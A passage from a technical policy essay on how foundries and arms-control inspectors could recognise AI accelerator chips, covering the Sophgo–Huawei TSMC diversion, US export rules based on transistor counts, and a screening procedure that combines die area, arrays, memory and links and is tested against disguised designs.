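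The size of the die is also uncertain. The original Ascend 910's compute die measures about 456 mm², while published figures for the 910B's die are about 665 mm². The size of the order fits the larger die better. At a commonly estimated price of about $10,000 per 7 nm wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, so 3 million dies would require 60 usable dies per wafer. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm², which implies a yield of 75%, plausible for a mature process. It has room for about 124 dies of 456 mm², which implies a surprisingly low yield of 48%.

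The exact number of dies is uncertain, but it is large enough to matter for an arms-control agreement. The 910B's published speed is about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a third of an H100's. Three million dies would therefore match the published speed of about 970,000 H100s, nearly 200 times the size of Scher and Thiergart's hidden cluster.

### What TSMC could have seen

Sophgo had ordered these wafers openly, TSMC had made the masks, and the wafers were in TSMC's own production records, so TSMC did not have to search for them. Random sampling would have added nothing, because the only false statement was about what the die was and who would receive it.

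The first clue was that the die, at 665 mm², was much larger than most dies at a fab, though cryptocurrency companies and server makers also order unusual chips in large numbers. The second clue was its layout. The original Ascend 910 has 32 identical cores, each with 4,096 16-bit MAC units, for a total of about 131,000, which is 50% more than NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card has. Huawei changed the number of cores in the 910B but kept the general design. The die also needed contacts for several HBM stacks, which almost no similar-looking chips have.

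TSMC could also have used software to compare Sophgo's layout with that of the Ascend 910, which it had made earlier, and to flag similar blocks. An inspector would usually not have the earlier chip's layout. Some contracts forbid this kind of comparison, and it is not public whether TSMC's contract with Sophgo did.

None of this proves that TSMC knew. TechSpot says TSMC apparently supplied the dies inadvertently. TSMC has since warned investors that violations by its business partners could lead to investigations and penalties. But the chip's physical design contained evidence that it was an accelerator, and someone looking for that evidence would probably have found it. TSMC had little obligation to look, and its customer had a strong reason to describe the chip as something else.

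### From a warning sign to a presumption

In October 2023, a year before the discovery, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added a warning sign based on a chip's physical features, called Red Flag 19, to its guidance for foundries. If a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, the foundry should assume that the product probably needed a licence, whatever performance the customer stated. The foundry then had to ask about the buyer, the use and the destination. If the answers did not resolve the concern, it had to consult the Bureau or apply for a licence.

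Sophgo's die might have passed this test. NVIDIA's A100, which TSMC also made at 7 nm, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm², or about 66 million per mm². At that density, a 665 mm² die would have about 44 billion. Yet the 910B's speed gives it a TPP of about 5,100, above the US limit of 4,800. The Bureau later acknowledged in general terms that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed its performance limits. The warning also depended on HBM, which another company could attach after the wafers had left TSMC.

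In January 2025 the Bureau reversed the burden of proof for logic dies made at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging firm exports such a die, the Bureau presumes that it is a data-centre AI chip above the stricter performance limit, and the firm needs a licence unless it can rebut the presumption. Other sellers, such as a shop exporting finished phones, do not face this presumption.

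The exporter can rebut it in three ways:

- The Bureau trusts the designer. It approved 33 companies at the outset, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. It also accepted "authorized" designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, provided they had no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo and let the foundry report on their orders.
- The foundry packages the die itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
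- A packaging firm approved by the Bureau does the packaging and makes the same attestation. The first list had 24 firms.

Under the second and third routes, the limit is 30 billion transistors until the end of 2026, with or without HBM. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The Bureau's explanation does not mention 2028.

The Bureau chose these tests because a foundry and a packaging firm can check them together, whereas the foundry mostly relies on the customer's form for the arithmetic speed. The Bureau also preferred to deal with foundries because few can make advanced dies, while there are far more designers and packaging firms.

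From the start, the rule required more than physical tests. For each authorized designer, the foundry fills in a form about the customer's legitimacy, with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether someone seems to be paying too much. The foundry also reports the quantities sold every quarter. Designers were due to lose authorized status in April 2026 unless they had applied for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer can keep the status for only 180 days while the Bureau considers its application.

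### How large a die with 30 billion transistors is

Because the Bureau's formula multiplies die area by the density of the process, each limit corresponds to a die area on a given process. The next table uses estimated densities for TSMC's processes. Those for 5 and 2 nm were used earlier to estimate transistor counts, and those for 16, 7 and 3 nm are commonly cited figures.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Area at 30 billion (mm²) | Area at 35 billion (mm²) | Area at 40 billion (mm²) |
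|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 28.9 | 1,038 | 1,211 | 1,384 |
| 7 nm | 91.2 | 329 | 384 | 439 |
| 5 nm | 137.6 | 218 | 254 | 291 |
| 3 nm | 216 | 139 | 162 | 185 |
| 2 nm | 313 | 96 | 112 | 128 |

At 16 nm, no single die can reach the rule's transistor limit, because even a die of 858 mm², the largest the reticle allows, would hold only 24.8 billion transistors. A package would need at least two large dies to exceed the limit. At 2 nm, a single die the size of a phone processor is enough.

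The limits rise more slowly than density. The estimated density more than doubles between the 5 nm and 2 nm processes, while the limit for packages without HBM rises by a third between 2026 and 2029. A designer who moves to a newer process therefore has to make a smaller chip to stay below the limit, even if the chip is not for AI.

The density for 2 nm is also the least certain. TSMC has advertised a gain of at least 15% over its 3 nm process, which would give about 248 million transistors per mm² and raise the area needed for 30 billion transistors from 96 to 121 mm². A phone processor of 105 mm², the size of Apple's A18 Pro, would have 33 billion transistors at the higher density and 26 billion at the lower, so the foundry would have to choose a density before it could tell whether the chip needed a licence.

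### Which chips cross the line

The next table applies the formula to chips for phones, laptops and gaming, and to three accelerators, counting one die for each. Some die areas are approximate, and the Ascend row assumes the larger of the two sizes.

| Chip | Process | Die area (mm²) | Maker's count (billion) | Formula (billion) | 30 billion or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq's first chip (accelerator) | 14 nm | 725 | 26.8 | 21 | No |
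| Apple A18 Pro (phone) | 3 nm | 105 | not published | 23 | No |
| Xiaomi XRING O1 (phone) | 3 nm | 109 | 19 | 24 | No |
| NVIDIA RTX 5060 (gaming GPU) | 5 nm | 181 | 21.9 | 25 | No |
| Microsoft Xbox Series X (games console) | 7 nm | 360 | 15.3 | 33 | Yes |
| Apple M4 (laptop) | 3 nm | 165 | 28 | 36 | Yes |
| NVIDIA RTX 5070 (gaming GPU) | 5 nm | 263 | 31.1 | 36 | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend 910B (accelerator) | 7 nm | 665 | not published | 61 | Yes |
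| NVIDIA RTX 5090 (gaming GPU) | 5 nm | 750 | 92.2 | 103 | Yes |
| NVIDIA H100 (accelerator) | 5 nm | 814 | 80 | 112 | Yes |

Phone processors up to the 3 nm generation stay below the threshold, as do small gaming GPUs. A good laptop chip or a mid-range gaming GPU exceeds it. The Xbox chip exceeds it only because the formula puts its transistor count at more than twice the actual number. Some car chips exceed it by any count. The Chinese carmaker Nio says its 5 nm driving chip has more than 50 billion transistors.

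These false flags caused little trouble at first, because Apple, NVIDIA and AMD (which designed the Xbox chip with Microsoft) were on the approved list and did not need to rely on the transistor count. The count mattered for companies that were not trusted, such as Xiaomi, which could not become an approved or authorized designer because it is Chinese. A foundry or approved packaging firm could still attest that Xiaomi's phone chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

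Sophgo's die would have failed the test even if TSMC had believed everything Sophgo told it about the chip. The formula gives the die 61 billion transistors, or 42 billion if it had the original Ascend's smaller area. Sophgo was not an approved designer, and its Chinese headquarters ruled out authorized status. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence for every shipment.

### Accelerators that stay below it

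Groq's first chip, at the top of the table, performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 6,000, above the limit of 4,800. Its die has fewer than 30 billion transistors by both Groq's own count and the formula. It reaches this speed on an old process by using small 8-bit multipliers and keeping its data in SRAM. The export controls would still cover such a chip because of its actual performance, but a foundry would not flag it from the transistor count.

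A modern process makes the gap wider. The earlier example of a chip that exceeds only the performance-density limit, a quarter of an H100, would occupy about 204 mm² and count as 28 billion transistors. A foundry could truthfully attest that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors, even if it contained HBM.

The Bureau wrote that a package below the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That fairly describes the products companies were selling in January 2025, most of which were far larger, but it does not reliably predict what a company would design once it knew the limit.

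To stay below the limit, the maker has to put the four small dies in separate packages, because the Bureau adds up the dies in a package. The dies then have to be connected through SerDes, which takes far more energy per bit than links within a package. The disguise loss is therefore higher than the near-zero loss from splitting a die within one package. But accelerators in separate packages already train networks together, so the loss is probably still well below that from leaving out the matrix-multiply arrays.

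### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for nearly all of the US industry's revenue, filed comments on the rule in March 2025. It accepted the need for export controls but thought the presumption covered too many harmless chips. Chip companies benefit from looser rules, but several of the objections are practical, and an inspector under an agreement would run into the same problems.

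The association wanted the Bureau to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. Under the rule, a foundry had to rebut the presumption even for a tiny controller that was clearly not an accelerator. By the formula, 10 billion transistors take up 110 mm² at 7 nm, 73 mm² at 5 nm and 46 mm² at 3 nm, so the exemption would have covered many products.

A large processor could escape the rule if it were split into chiplets that are each exempt. Ten dies of 9 billion transistors each would all be exempt when they left the foundry, but could then be combined in a package of 90 billion. AMD's accelerator chiplets are not much larger than such dies, at about 16 billion transistors each by the formula. The association seems to have anticipated this problem, since it suggested that the Bureau could, if necessary, limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, such as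 die-to-die connections. With that condition the exemption looks reasonable, but the foundry would have to check each small die for such connections, which is more work than measuring its area.

To save money, several chip designers often put their prototypes on one set of masks, and each gets a few hundred dies. The association said these were too few to support AI applications and asked the Bureau to exempt them. As a fallback, it proposed a ceiling of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer for each production run. If each prototype were equivalent to a quarter of an H100, 600 dies would equal 150 H100s. That would hardly matter to a state that wants to train the largest networks, but it is more than nine times the 16 H100s at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring a cluster, and a customer could book several runs.

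The association also asked for an exemption for the test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process. The foundry may have to send these chips to a packaging firm and get them back. Exempting them is easy to justify as long as somebody confirms that they return.

A more basic problem is that when a separate firm does the packaging, the foundry needs that firm's attestation before it can ship the wafers. The firm has not yet received the dies, so it can only describe the package it plans to build. The association said an accurate attestation was impossible at that point. It also noted that only the company that assembles a package can verify the count, although the Bureau's criteria allowed firms that merely test chips to apply for approval.

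This weakens the claim that the foundry and packager can together verify the transistor count. The area of each die is fixed when the wafers leave the fab, but the maker has only promised how many dies will go in each package and could break that promise later. An agreement could require a second statement after packaging, to be checked against the number of dies shipped, much as the US rule for older HBM requires exporters to count the stacks that come back.

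Finally, the association wanted the Bureau to exclude dummy transistors from the count. The formula uses only area, so this change would make the foundry rely on the designer's layout again.

### Eighteen months of doubt

The presumption that a die is an AI chip matters only if AI chips need a licence for the die's destination. The January 2025 foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement from a companion regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that regulation, which Alper explains created uncertainty about the foundry rule as well.

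The uncertainty mainly concerned designers outside China. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in an August 2026 letter that it was unclear whether a foundry could send unpackaged advanced dies to an unapproved designer abroad without the checks in the rule (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*). He described Sophgo as a front company through which Huawei had obtained "millions" of dies. He also asked the Bureau to make clear that the rule was still in effect, according to the committee's press release, *Moolenaar* (2026).

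A July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had made a similar complaint, describing the loophole as still open and citing reports that an unknown number of high-end chips might be reaching Beijing through it. The Bureau seems to have regarded the rule as valid, since it extended one of the deadlines in April 2026. But a foundry could reasonably have been unsure whether it needed a licence for a designer in Singapore.

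The House Select Committee on China also found that Chinese firms were using shell companies to evade the foundry checks. A foundry might not recognize a shell company in a third country as Chinese, and if the company's chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, the foundry could clear the order without asking who was behind it.

### The change of November 2026

A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes the transistor-count routes to many designers. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in the Korean trade newspaper *Electronic Times*, foundries and packaging firms can no longer use a transistor count to clear a chip if its designer is in China, Russia or another country on three US lists of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these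 places. The only remaining way to rebut the presumption is for the designer to be approved or authorized.

The January 2025 rule bars designers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China from applying for approval, though a designer in Singapore still can. These designers now need a licence for every logic die at 16 nm or below, whatever its size. The requirement applies equally to Xiaomi's phone chip, which has 19 billion transistors, and Huawei's accelerator. Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau will take comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

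The effects appeared within days. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TSMC will halt some orders at 16 nm and below unless the customers obtain US licences. Chinese designers will mostly have to use 28 and 40 nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip, has a TPP of about 730, less than a twentieth of an H100's. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) says that the rule threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Samsung has also paused some deliveries.

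The new rule flags every advanced logic chip from Chinese designers, so for those designers it does very badly on the measure used for the five physical signs, the share of other chips that a test wrongly flags. It misses no accelerator from a designer that the foundry knows to be Chinese, but only because it no longer distinguishes accelerators from other advanced logic chips.

There is some evidence that the United States tried to identify AI chips by their physical features and gave up. The change was reportedly meant to stop Chinese-owned shell companies in South-East Asia from dividing AI chips into packages below the transistor limit. The quarter-size H100 shows that such a design would be practical. If customers were doing this, they were designing around the transistor limit to evade the rule, as NVIDIA had designed the A800 around the 600 GB/s link limit.

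However, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the change provides oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced production in third countries. It does not say in its summary that the transistor count had misidentified any chip, and the count still applies to unapproved designers elsewhere. The 30-billion-transistor limit would easily have caught the die involved in the one large diversion on public record. That case shows what happens when a foundry relies on its customer's description, but it is little evidence of how well a physical test works.

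Checking the designer's ownership can also fail if the real owner is hidden. The new rule would stop Sophgo, which was openly Chinese, but it might not stop a company in Taiwan or Japan with a hidden owner. Such a company could claim authorized status, and the foundry would then not need a transistor count. An investigator would have to find the owner through company registers and bank records, even though the die on the wafer might be as large and recognisable as Huawei's.

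An international agreement could not easily copy the ownership test. The Bureau can divide designers into trusted and untrusted ones because the United States writes the rule alone and does not apply it to companies such as NVIDIA in the same way. Under an agreement, inspectors would be checking fabs in signatory countries, and the government that vouches for a designer might be the one that is cheating. An agreement could more easily adopt the presumption, treating every advanced die above a certain area as an accelerator until its maker showed otherwise. Inspectors would then not have to prove what an unfamiliar circuit does. At 2 nm, though, a limit of 30 billion transistors would also cover phone chips.

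## Combining the signs and testing them on similar and disguised chips

Phone chips made at 2 nm, including Apple's A20 Pro, are already on sale, according to TrendForce's *TSMC August Revenue Tops NT$500B for First Time* (2026). An inspector can't tell such a chip from a small accelerator by area and process alone, and so has to combine several signs. It makes sense to start with checks that are cheap and reveal little, and to save destructive checks for designs that the earlier ones can't clear.

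### A screening procedure

The procedure below uses a TPP of 4,800, the stricter American limit, as the dividing line. An agreement could choose another number without changing the order of the checks.

| Check | Equipment | Result that clears the design | Result that settles it as an accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process and area | Fab's process record, ruler | Planar transistors, or a die too small to reach the limit and without fine contacts for joining other dies | None |
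| Memory and link contacts | Optical microscope | Memory below 150 GB/s, links below 100 GB/s and no fine contacts | None |
| Multipliers | Infrared microscope, then electron microscope on one sacrificed die | Too few multipliers in the whole package to reach the limit | Enough multipliers, plus HBM or at least 0.5 MB of SRAM per mm² |
| Timed test | Working package, test bench | A slow result, if the maker also proves that any unused multipliers are permanently off | A fast result, whatever the chip's label |

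The inspector needs to do this only once per design, and can then compare later wafers with the approved one. The maker can end the check at any time by declaring the design an accelerator, since the agreement would then count it.

The area below which a die can be ruled out depends on the process. At the performance density of NVIDIA's B200, a 5 nm die needs about 210 mm² to reach a TPP of 4,800. At the density of the newer Rubin, a 3 nm die needs only 55 mm². Area therefore rules out a Bitcoin-mining chip of a few tens of mm² but not a current phone processor. The process alone doesn't rule out much of a leading fab's output either, since 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from processes at 7 nm or below (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*).

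The contact check can clear most phone and laptop chips because multipliers are of little use without data. Suppose a maker filled a phone-sized die with multipliers. In the idealised matrix multiplication from the section on SRAM, a chip that holds its results in 24 megabytes performs about 1,220 16-bit operations for each byte it reads. With memory at 150 GB/s, this chip can't exceed about 184 trillion operations per second, a TPP of 2,900. The maker could reach 4,800 by raising the SRAM to 64 megabytes, so the inspector should also take an infrared image of a few dies that pass. Even with the extra SRAM, the chip would generate only about two tokens per second for one user of a network with 70 gigabytes of weights.

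Counting multipliers exposes far more of the design, but commercial laboratories already do similar work. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* offers customers the layout of the accelerator's digital blocks and the areas of its logic, memory and analogue circuits. An inspector would also need to trace the circuits inside a compute unit. For its MI355X, AMD cut the number of active compute units on each compute die from 38 to 32 and doubled the 8-bit arithmetic of each unit, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone who only counted units would have concluded that the new die was slower, when it could do about 1.7 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per clock cycle.

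The inspector also has to know that the package on the test bench contains the die that was examined at the fab. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, describes an industry-standard identifier that fabs burn into each die. It typically encodes the die's production lot, wafer and position on the wafer, and an inspector can read it through test pins without opening the package. Cankaya infers from industry practice, not from a company statement, that TSMC keeps records of these identifiers. If it does, an inspector could trace a chip found in a server back to a wafer that the fab had declared as something else. Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the records so that any later change could be detected.

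### Accelerators that spread the signs over several dies

Examining a die with fine contacts on its own can't rule it out as part of an AI accelerator, because neighbouring dies may supply the features it lacks. AMD's newest accelerator is an extreme case, with twelve logic dies and twelve HBM stacks in one package (Chips and Cheese, *AMD’s Instinct MI455X*, 2026). The areas below are Chips and Cheese's estimates from a package on display (*CES 2026*, 2026), and the processes come from ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*.

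| Die | Number | Process | Area of each (mm²) | Signs on the die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 8 | 2 nm | at most 180 | Matrix-multiply arrays |
| Base | 2 | 3 nm | about 747 | Large area, HBM interface, 96 MB of SRAM |
| Input/output | 2 | 3 nm | about 220 | SerDes |

An inspector who required arrays and an HBM interface on the same die would miss all three. The compute dies are the most revealing. The package performs 40,260 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a TPP of about 161,000, so each compute die contributes a TPP of about 20,000, more than an entire H100, on less than a quarter of the area. An inspector who counted multipliers would flag a compute die even if the maker disclosed nothing about the other dies.

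The links are the sign most likely to move to a separate die. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin puts its input/output circuits on separate chiplets, and ServeTheHome describes a separate input/output die on Google's TPU 8i. The inspector should therefore ask the maker which dies will share a package, count the signs across all of them, and track each die to the packaging plant.

### Results for sixteen chips

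The next table scores seven accelerators and nine lookalikes by finished package. A chip shows a sign if it meets the following minimum:

- Area: 600 mm² of logic silicon, counting all the dies.
- Arrays: a TPP of 4,800. Makers publish speeds more often than numbers of multipliers.
- SRAM: 0.5 megabytes per mm².
- HBM: at least one stack.
- Links: 600 GB/s, adding both directions.

An asterisk marks a score that depends on an estimate, usually because the maker doesn't publish the die area.

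| Chip | Area | Arrays | SRAM | HBM | Links | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accelerators** | | | | | | |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Yes | Yes | No* | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| AMD MI455X | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Google TPU 8i | Yes* | Yes | No* | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Yes* | Yes | No* | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Yes | Yes | No* | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Groq 3 LPU | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
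| Cerebras WSE-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| **Lookalikes** | | | | | | |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 (gaming GPU) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| AMD Venice (server processor) | Yes | No* | Yes* | No | Yes | 3 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P (server processor) | Yes | Yes* | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| Apple M4 (laptop) | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Apple A18 Pro (phone) | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 5 (switch) | Yes* | No | No* | No | Yes | 2 |
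| Broadcom Jericho 4 (router) | Yes* | No | No* | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| AMD Virtex VU13P (FPGA) | Yes* | No | No* | No | Yes | 2 |
| Bitcoin-mining chip | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

Some of these scores are close to the cutoffs. Chips and Cheese estimates from the measured areas that each of Venice's eight core dies has 128 megabytes of cache, assuming AMD keeps its usual ratio of cache to cores. The total would be 1,024 megabytes on about 2,030 mm² of logic silicon, just over the SRAM minimum. The Xeon's score for arrays depends on its clock speed during matrix work. Cerebras doesn't meet the links criterion because most of its communication stays within the wafer, and its 2024 system has only about 300 GB/s of external bandwidth.

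| Test | Accelerators missed (of 7) | Lookalikes flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0 | 6 |
| Arrays | 0 | 2 |
| SRAM | 5 | 1 |
| HBM | 2 | 1 |
| Links | 1 | 5 |
| Area and links | 1 | 5 |
| Arrays and links | 1 | 1 |
| Arrays and HBM | 2 | 0 |
| Arrays, plus HBM or SRAM | 0 | 0 |
| At least three signs | 0 | 3 |
| At least four signs | 1 | 0 |

Arrays are the best single sign. Using them alone misclassifies two lookalikes, but both can do a lot of matrix arithmetic. Requiring both arrays and fast memory of either type classifies every chip here correctly. Adding up the signs does worse because three weak signs can outweigh the absence of arrays, as they do for the router.

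The perfect score is only weak evidence that the combined test is accurate. The sample consists of well-known products chosen to include difficult cases, so its error rates are only illustrative. Even if the nine lookalikes were a random sample, a test that wrongly flagged 28% of all such chips would have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The sample also has no accelerator with ordinary memory. NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 server card, for example, would get the same scores as the RTX 5090, so the combined test would miss it.

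Sending chips like the RTX 5090 and the Xeon on to the timed test is safer than raising the limit for arrays to clear them. A TPP limit of 8,000 would clear the RTX 5090 and probably the Xeon without clearing any accelerator in the table, but it was chosen to fit these sixteen chips, and a faster gaming card could exceed it within one product generation. Under the full procedure, area clears the mining chip, the contact check clears the phone and laptop chips, and the multiplier count clears Venice, the switch, the router and the FPGA, which leaves only the gaming GPU and the Xeon for the timed test.

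### How many flags would be wrong at a real foundry

The table has almost as many accelerators as lookalikes, but a foundry's output is more varied. TSMC's sales give a rough idea of the mix. *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports that AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of the company's 2025 revenue. High-performance computing, a broader category, brought in 58%, and smartphones 29%. The broader category is a poor guide to the number of accelerators because it also includes desktop and laptop processors, as TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* points out.

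Suppose 18% of wafers carry accelerators, in line with their share of revenue, and a sign appears on 95% of accelerators and 10% of other chips, as the opening section assumed. Out of 1,000 wafers, the inspector would correctly flag 171 of the 180 with accelerators and wrongly flag 82 of the other 820. About a third of the flags would be wrong, even though the test makes few errors on either group.

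If the inspector flags a wafer only when it also shows a second, independent sign with the same error rates, the wrong flags fall from 82 to 8, while the correct ones fall only from 171 to 162. Wrong flags then make up 5% of all flags, but the inspector misses 18 accelerator wafers instead of 9.

Accelerators make up a much smaller share of chip designs than of revenue, because they sell in large volumes at high prices. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. It does not say how many were accelerators, but 1% is a plausible guess, which would be about 127.

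| Mix | Signs required | Accelerators flagged | Other chips flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 accelerators in 1,000 wafers | 1 | 171 | 82 | 32% |
| | 2 | 162 | 8 | 5% |
| 127 accelerators in 12,682 designs | 1 | 121 | 1,256 | 91% |
| | 2 | 115 | 126 | 52% |
| | 3 | 109 | 13 | 10% |

When an inspector wrongly flags chips, the number of designs determines how many makers have to answer questions and give up confidential information, and the number of wafers determines how much production is delayed. Clearing chips made on old processes first leaves fewer designs to flag by mistake, since many of the 12,682 products probably use those processes.

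The mix is also changing, with high-performance computing rising to 66% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC (2026), and to 68% in the third, according to 黃. If accelerators account for the whole increase since 2025, they now make up about 28% of revenue. The single sign would then flag 266 of every 1,000 wafers correctly and 72 wrongly, so the share of wrong flags would fall to 21% without any improvement in the test.

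These calculations assume the signs are independent, but real signs often occur together. Among the nine lookalikes, six are large and five have fast links. If the two signs were independent, about three chips would show both. All five chips with fast links are also large, because fitting so many lanes takes a long die edge or several dies. Requiring large area as well as fast links therefore removes no false flags. Arrays and HBM are a better combination because gaming GPUs have arrays and routers have HBM for unrelated reasons.

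### An accelerator sold as a gaming GPU

The makers in the examples so far were not trying to deceive anyone. A determined maker could disguise the whole chip as another product. A gaming GPU is the obvious choice because it already has large arrays and fast memory.

The simplest method is to buy or make ordinary gaming GPUs and use them for AI. In the training example from the section on links, an RTX 5090 would do the arithmetic at 42% of the H100's speed and exchange data over PCIe. Each step would take 4.2 seconds instead of 1.6 if the cards only averaged gradients, and 4.5 seconds instead of 1.5 if they shared every layer. After allowing for the RTX 5090's slightly smaller die, the disguise loss is about 60%. This estimate assumes that both chips reach the same fraction of their peak speed and ignores the gaming card's smaller memory, which would make large networks harder to train.

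MIRI, the American research institute where Scher and colleagues work, mentions this method, buying many gaming GPUs and modifying them for AI, as one way for chips to escape monitoring. It considers the method "very susceptible to detection" but does not explain why. The large purchases, altered cards and electricity supply would all be visible outside the fab, but there would be nothing to detect on the wafer because the dies would be genuine gaming GPUs.

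A maker could reduce the loss by designing a false gaming GPU with as many tensor cores as an H100 and just enough graphics circuits to produce a picture. An inspector would find the extra tensor cores, but the maker could say that future games need them. Running a game is a better test. Only four of the H100's 132 working processor blocks can run the programs that draw graphics, so it runs games very slowly for a chip of its size. To reach a normal frame rate for its die size, a false gaming GPU would have to devote a lot of area to graphics circuits, leaving less for AI.

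### An accelerator combined with a network switch

An AI accelerator could also be passed off as a network chip, because real network chips have large dies, fast links and sometimes HBM. They can have a reason to do arithmetic, too. ServeTheHome reports that the input/output die of Google's TPU 8i combines results from different chips next to the networking hardware, so the data doesn't have to travel to the compute die.

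Suppose a maker gives half of a package to switching and half to matrix arithmetic, with half the capacity of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 and half the speed of an H100. The package would have 12,800 GB/s of link bandwidth and a TPP of 7,900. Its ratio of TPP to link bandwidth would be 0.6, below the minimum of 1 suggested earlier, so it would pass as a switch. The disguise loss would be about 50%, or less if the maker could sell the switching half.

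The inspector can catch it by calculating how much arithmetic the declared function needs. The links bring in 6,400 GB/s, or 3.2 trillion 16-bit numbers per second. Adding each number to a running total takes 3.2 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of 51. The hybrid's TPP is more than 150 times that. Addition also requires only adders, so a large grid of multipliers would need another explanation. The same approach works for other declared functions if the inspector can calculate how much arithmetic they need. This is harder for a gaming GPU, because there is no natural limit to how much arithmetic a game can use.

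### AI work on phone chips

At the other extreme, a state could avoid suspicious chips and connect large numbers of phone processors instead. The next table shows how many it would need if it used Apple's A18 Pro, which performs 35 trillion operations per second (assumed to be on 8-bit numbers) and reads about 60 GB/s from memory.

| | To match one H100 | To match one Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillion) | 1,979 | 17,500 |
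| Phone chips for the arithmetic | 57 | 500 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 22,000 |
| Phone chips for the bandwidth | 56 | 367 |
| Phone silicon for both (mm²) | about 6,000 | 52,500 |
| Accelerator's logic silicon (mm²) | 814 | about 1,600 |
| Ratio of silicon areas | 7 | 33 |

Rubin is the fairer comparison because TSMC makes both Rubin and the A18 Pro on 3 nm processes. A wafer has room for about 608 phone chips, enough to replace 1.2 Rubin packages, while a wafer of Rubin dies supplies 32 packages. The disguise loss is about 96%, the highest of any disguise considered here. Most of a phone chip is processor cores and graphics, camera and video circuits that contribute little to a neural network.

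Phone chips would also be slow for each user. A phone typically has around 8 gigabytes of memory, so 70 gigabytes of weights would take at least nine phone chips. With pipeline parallelism, only one chip at a time would work on a user's token, so that user would get no more than 60/70, or 0.86, tokens per second, compared with 48 on an H100. Adding chips would serve more users but would not speed up each user's answer. Splitting each layer across the chips could speed it up, but phones lack the fast links this needs.

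A phone's slow connection limits training less than one might expect, because a slow chip produces less data to send. Its USB connection carries 10 gigabits per second each way, or 2.5 GB/s in total. The A18 Pro's ratio of TPP to link bandwidth is then about 112, twice the RTX 5090's, but training might still be feasible, especially with methods such as DiLoCo that communicate rarely. The neural unit is a bigger obstacle because Apple designed it to run finished networks. A state would have to write its own training software for it or get a chip designer to change it.

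A 96% loss may still not be enough to protect an agreement, because phone wafers are so plentiful. The 10,000 diverted phone wafers in the opening section's example would hold about 6 million chips, which on paper could do as much arithmetic as 107,000 H100s. No inspection of the silicon would reveal the plan, but the assembly work might, since somebody would have to connect 6 million processors to boards, power and one another, and give each its own memory. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task for verification, saying that states need assurance that nobody has hidden AI data centres or "large, decentralized collections of AI chips".

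### Classifying by purpose or by capability

A maker of phone chips or switches can truthfully say that its product is not for AI, and the product's poor AI performance supports the claim. The maker of a gaming GPU may be just as truthful, but the claim is of little use to an inspector. NVIDIA puts the same die in the RTX 5090 and in server cards, so the die's use may still be undecided when the wafer leaves the fab, and the buyer can change that use later.

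This matters because an agreement may limit computations regardless of which chips run them. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need 79 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and an RTX 5090 running at the same fraction of its peak would need 189. A thousand RTX 5090s could finish in 69 days if their links and memory didn't slow them down. Scher and colleagues call verification practical partly because AI chips are expensive and specialised, but gaming GPUs are expensive without being specialised.

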